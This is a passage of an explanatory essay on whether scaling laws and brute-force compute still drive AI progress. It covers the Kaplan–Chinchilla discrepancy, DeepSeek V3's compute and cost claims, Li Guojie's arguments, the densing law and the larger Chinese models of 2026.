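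Almeida's diagnosis is probably not the main explanation either. Lilian Weng's *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (2026) had reviewed the dispute on 24 June, less than two weeks before the article spread. Weng, a former OpenAI vice-president who co-founded Thinking Machines Lab, describes scaling laws as fundamentally about "how to allocate precious compute optimally". According to DeepTech深科技's summary, *翁荔最新博文深度拆解Scaling Laws* (2026), Weng attributes the discrepancy to the OpenAI team using smaller models and leaving some parameters out of the count, which caused an error that grew when people extended the curve to much larger models. OpenAI's rule was a reasonable approximation within the range it tested.

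The missing parameters belong to the embedding layer, a table that turns each token into a list of numbers. This table can hold most of a small model's parameters but only a tiny share of a large one's. Pearce and Song, whose study Weng relies on, give a formula by which a model with one million other parameters has about 5.7 million in total, and a model with 100 million others has about 122 million. The second model is 100 times larger than the first by OpenAI's count, but only about 21 times larger by the full count. Leaving out the table therefore exaggerates how fast models should grow.

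Pearce and Song tested this by training five very small models. When they counted every parameter, the best size grew as C^0.49, close to Chinchilla's rule. When they left out the embeddings, the exponent rose to 0.74, almost exactly OpenAI's figure. Changing the learning-rate schedule made much less difference. Their largest model had only 4.6 million parameters, so the test can't rule out that the schedule matters more at larger sizes. But the rebuttal cites a separate replication by Porian and colleagues, who recovered the Chinchilla rule even with a constant learning rate. They attributed OpenAI's different result to other details of the 2020 set-up, including compute that OpenAI hadn't counted.

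The charge of waste is better supported. Pearce and Song themselves write that the conflicting estimates led to inefficient use of "vast amounts of compute". By the Chinchilla formula, a model with a better balance of parameters and training data could have matched Gopher's loss with between a third and a half of the compute, depending on whose constants one uses. But "all burned for nothing" is wrong, because DeepMind did get a working model.

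Developers have since moved away from Chinchilla's rule too, this time on purpose. The rule is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, which gives the best model for a fixed training budget but leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or almost 1,900 per parameter. *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* explains that with enough users, a company saves more by running a small model than it spends on the extra training.

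## Did DeepSeek show that brute force is no longer needed?

No. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, showed that careful engineering can greatly reduce the compute a strong model needs. But its V3 model still took about ten times the compute of GPT-3, and its 2026 flagship has more than twice as many parameters as V3.

Many people in China nevertheless saw DeepSeek as a refutation of 大力出奇迹. The company released V3 in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, on 20 January 2025. R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tests, and investors wondered whether AI companies needed so many chips. Shares in the chip maker Nvidia fell 17% in a day, erasing $589 billion of its market value. On 18 February, *锚定AI普惠“新坐标”* in the overseas edition of People's Daily (2025) reversed the slogan and summed up R1 as 小力创造奇迹, "small force creates miracles".

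### Li Guojie's argument for a turning point

Li Guojie made a more careful version of this argument in February 2025. Li wrote that some people treat the scaling law as an axiom (公理), when it is a conjecture (猜想) based on a few years of experience with large models, and that for investors it is a bet on one technical route.

Li's main objection is that steady gains in performance require exponential growth in model size, data and compute. Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, by Li's figures, the number of parameters grew about tenfold, the number of chips nearly 24-fold and the total compute nearly 70-fold. No input can keep growing like that. Li compares this growth to the speed of airliners and the clock rates of chips, which rose for years and then levelled off. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't help predict when the growth will stop.

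Li concluded that DeepSeek marked a change in how developers train AI, from the 外延式 ("extensive") stage of 大力出奇迹 to an 内涵式 ("intensive") stage of optimising whole systems. The terms are familiar from Chinese economics, where extensive growth comes from adding labour and capital, and intensive growth comes from getting more out of what the economy already has.

People who quote this passage tend to omit Li's qualifications. Li also wrote that there was no basis (没有根据) for saying the scaling law had reached its end, since artificial neural networks were still at least a hundred times less complex than the connections in a human brain. Li added that DeepSeek's success did not negate the importance of compute, and expected running models to become the main source of demand for it.

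DeepSeek did not change Li's mind either. Li submitted *Historic Breakthroughs and Great Challenges in Intelligent Computing Technology* (2025) to a journal on 15 December 2024, before V3 or R1 came out, and one of its headings already said that the scaling law might have hit a ceiling. Li also partly defended brute force in the review, writing that miracles appeared (出现奇迹) only once models had hundreds of billions or even trillions of parameters. Critics deride large models as 暴力美学, the "aesthetics of brute force", but Li considered the approach reasonable for a certain period. Li noted that people had been announcing the end of Moore's law for years while some company always found a way to extend it, and that the growth of models might likewise continue for several years. Li also called solving the shortage of compute a precondition for progress.

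One of the examples in the February article is weaker than it looks. Researchers trained a reasoning model called s1 for less than $50 of cloud computing, using 16 chips for 26 minutes, and Li reports that it outperformed OpenAI's o1-preview. But they started from Alibaba's Qwen model and trained it on answers from Google's Gemini, so the $50 covered only the last step of a process on which those two companies had already spent far more.

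### How much force V3 took

V3 is a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for each token. According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. The usual estimate of training compute, counting only the active parameters, is:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

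This is about ten times the compute of GPT-3, which was released in 2020, and roughly a sixth of that of GPT-4, the leading American model of 2023. Outsiders commonly estimate GPT-4's compute at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and Li's factor of 70 gives nearly the same number.

Much of the saving came from the mixture of experts. A model that used all 671 billion parameters for every token would have needed 18 times the compute on the same text. In V3, most layers contain 256 specialised experts and one shared expert. For each token, a small routing component scores the specialised experts and picks a few with the highest scores. It can end up picking the same experts repeatedly and leaving the others idle. Earlier designs added a penalty for imbalance to the training loss, but a large penalty makes the model perform worse. DeepSeek instead added a small adjustment to each expert's score, lowering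 it for overused experts and raising it for underused ones. The adjustment affects which experts get the token, but not how much weight their outputs receive.

The company also worked around the limits of its hardware. The H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 that complied with American export rules at the time, has the same computing power but slower links between chips. DeepSeek wrote software that sends data between chips while they are calculating, which avoids most of the delay. It also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take less memory and time than the usual 16-bit ones.

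All this is ingenious, but it doesn't break the scaling laws. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas to predict how much compute it should take to train a model like V3. It predicted 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations and about 2.5 million chip-hours, while DeepSeek reported 2.8 million chip-hours. This comparison doesn't show whether V3 performs better than expected for the compute used.

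The wider trend is a better test of that. V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three or four each year, a developer in late 2024 should have been able to match GPT-4 with between a seventh and a twelfth of its compute. V3 used about a sixth and was the better model, so it was impressive but close to the trend. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, makes the same point and adds that people noticed this time because the company was Chinese.

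DeepSeek's report presents efficiency as a way to scale. It introduces V3 with the words "we scale up our models", and says the new software will let the company enlarge its models further with little extra overhead.

### What the $5.6 million leaves out

V3's most famous number is its training cost of $5.576 million. DeepSeek got it by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek says in its report that this covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The figure also leaves out salaries and the purchase price of the chips.

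The bill also leaves out the cost of making a model in the R1 series, from which DeepSeek transferred reasoning skills to V3. Partly because of this transfer, DeepSeek needed only 5,000 of the chip-hours for post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. The January 2025 paper on R1 gave no figure for compute either.

Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had access to about 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H800. They put the cost of the servers at about $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to operate them. High-Flyer had bought 10,000 older A100 chips in 2021, before the export restrictions. DeepSeek hasn't confirmed the estimates, and the chips also served other purposes, including trading. But even if the estimates are several times too high, a company needs to spend far more than $5.6 million before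 it can train V3 for that amount.

Chinese comparisons often missed this. The article *DeepSeek* (Wu, Liao and Zhao, 2025) compares V3's cost with about $100 million for GPT-4o and $190 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Those two figures are outsiders' estimates and may not cover the same expenses. The compute comparison with GPT-4 is safer, and it suggests a saving of about sixfold rather than twentyfold or thirtyfold.

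Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, has not presented the company as an opponent of scaling. In remarks quoted by People's Daily, he complained that people in China had got used to Moore's law "falling from the sky" (从天而降), with better hardware and software arriving every 18 months while they lay at home, and that they treated the scaling law the same way. He said a Western-led technical community had worked for generations to produce this progress, and that China should now contribute. He gave a similar explanation for China's shortage of good domestic chips, saying that many had failed to develop because their makers lacked a technical community and had only second-hand information. He doesn't use the slogan 大力出奇迹 in any of these remarks.

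### A law of density

Liu Zhiyuan, a Tsinghua University professor and chief scientist of the start-up ModelBest, has proposed "capability density" as an alternative to measuring models by size alone. Liu's group calculates it by dividing the number of parameters an older design would need to perform as well as the model by the number the model actually has. If the older design would need 6 billion parameters to reach a certain test score and a new model reaches it with 3 billion, the new model has a density of 2.

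Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, calculated this for 29 open models. They trained a series of small reference models, fitted a curve that predicts loss from size and data, and fitted a second curve that turns loss into test scores. They then used both curves in reverse to estimate how large a reference model would need to be to match each model's score. The highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. The later published figure is about 3.5 months. At that rate, a model could match one 11 times its size from a year earlier.

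Their example is MiniCPM, a 2.4-billion-parameter model released in February 2024. It did about as well as Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model released only four months earlier. Liu's group helped make MiniCPM, so the group has an interest in a measure that favours small models, but other developers' models follow the trend too.

The densing law can't replace scaling laws, because calculating density requires a scaling law. Density also doesn't account for training compute, only for the number of parameters. The reference model is always trained on one trillion tokens of text, while Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion. By the Chinchilla formula, the reference model would need between 23 and 52 billion parameters to reach the same loss, depending on whose constants one uses. Llama 3 would therefore have a density of about 3 to 6.5 from the extra data alone, and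 it would have used at least twice the training compute of the larger reference model. So some of the apparent progress beyond brute force comes from training on more data, which is also brute force.

The rest of the gain is real. Tsinghua University credits better architectures, training algorithms and data processing, which let the same compute go further. A company with a fixed number of chips can use the improvement to run a smaller model or train a better one of the same size. Xiao and colleagues prefer the first option and criticise blindly adding parameters, but their law doesn't favour either.

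The densing law also fails for one important ability, remembering facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested how many facts 100 open models from September 2023 to June 2026 had stored. If the law held, models of the same size should have gained about 15 percentage points a year. The actual gain was about a tenth of that, too small to distinguish from zero. Newer models reason better for their size, but they don't seem to remember more, so a developer who wants a model to know more still has to make it bigger.

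DeepSeek ran into the same limit. Ten months after Li announced the turn away from 大力出奇迹 that DeepSeek had supposedly caused, the company published *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), its report on a successor to V3. *DeepSeek-V3.2* says the model knew less about the world than the leading proprietary models because of "fewer total training FLOPs". It proposes scaling up the compute for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

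### Bigger models in 2026

DeepSeek followed its own advice, as the model sizes in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) show. So did Tang Jie's company, Zhipu, which called scaling "still one of the most important ways" to improve AI when it announced *GLM-5* (2026).

| | Total parameters | Active for each token |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion |
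| GLM-4.5 | 355 billion | 32 billion |
| GLM-5 | 744 billion | 40 billion |

Both companies more than doubled their models' total parameters but raised active parameters by only a quarter to a third. This gives a model much more room for knowledge while adding little to the compute needed for each token. Zhipu also increased its training text from 23 trillion to 28.5 trillion tokens, so GLM-5's pre-training took about twice the compute of V3's. Other Chinese flagships are larger still. Latent Space's *Death of Params*, a newsletter issue from August 2026, puts Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max and Moonshot's Kimi K3 at between two and three trillion parameters.

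Efficiency kept improving as well. In September 2026 *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reported that, in DeepSeek's internal tests, a model with 8 to 16 billion active parameters performed on a par with V4-Pro, which has 49 billion. Within a few months the company had built a much bigger model and then matched it with one that uses far less computation per token, so it is hard to see scale and efficiency as alternatives.

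In a post of August 2026, Tang Jie explained why the number of parameters has become such a poor guide. Latent Space quotes him as saying that a parameter count is meaningful only alongside the amount of data, where the developer spends the compute, and who will run the model under what conditions. TMTPost summarized his point as counting FLOPs instead of parameters, but its article is labelled as AI-generated.

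Tang's evidence was GLM-5.3. It has the same base model as GLM-5.2, but Zhipu gave it about another month of reinforcement learning on long tasks, some of which would take an experienced engineer several days. It scored 60 on an index of AI ability, up from 53 for GLM-5.2. According to SemiAnalysis, this put it level with Kimi K3, which has more than twice as many parameters. The improvement didn't need a bigger base model, but a month of this training also takes a lot of compute. Tang chose it because it offered the most room for improvement at the time, and didn't rule out a larger base model later.

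Wu and colleagues anticipated this shift in March 2025. They thought pre-training was close to its limit and expected progress to come from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. They were right about the sources of progress, but both methods still rely on compute to get better results, so Li's "intensive" stage has turned out to need plenty of inputs too.

Yang Hongxia, who defended the scaling law in September 2026, says it is little discussed because text is in short supply. Developers have used up the public data they could collect from the internet, Yang told the Guangzhou forum, according to Phoenix. Without more text, larger models would have too little for their size, as Gopher did. Yang proposes merging thousands of specialised models, each trained on good local data that never reached the public internet. Yang calls this "a new kind of scaling"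 (一种新的Scaling) and founded InfiX.ai, a company that works on distributed AI. Yang's explanation is plausible, but the claim that a merged model would beat the best centralised models in all their specialised fields is still a forecast.

### GPT-5's delay and the supply of chips

In February 2025 Li suggested that GPT-5's repeated delays might mean that scaling was losing its effect. OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, and there has been no sign of a plateau since. On Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI, the best model scored about 5% in July 2025. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026).

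That rules out a general plateau, but it doesn't show that brute force alone was enough. Better training methods and more compute both contributed, and OpenAI hasn't published enough for outsiders to separate their effects. Li may even have been right that simply enlarging models was bringing smaller gains in early 2025, and other uses of compute may have compensated.

Later in 2025 the trade paper 中国电子报 (China Electronics News) reported that Chinese companies were still interested in large clusters, which would be surprising if DeepSeek had made brute force unnecessary. Many Chinese computing centres had stood idle in 2024 but became much busier after DeepSeek's release because so many people wanted to run its models. The industry also still believed in the scaling law. Staff at the telecoms company China Unicom thought the country might need three to five clusters of 100,000 chips each,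 though the company sells computing capacity and so has an interest in high demand.

American restrictions have since tightened. Chinese companies had been using Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them, but since 19 November 2026 the United States has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (November 2026). The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. Moonshot has a motive to emphasise the damage, but its forecast implies that it doesn't expect better algorithms to fully make up for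 the lost chips.
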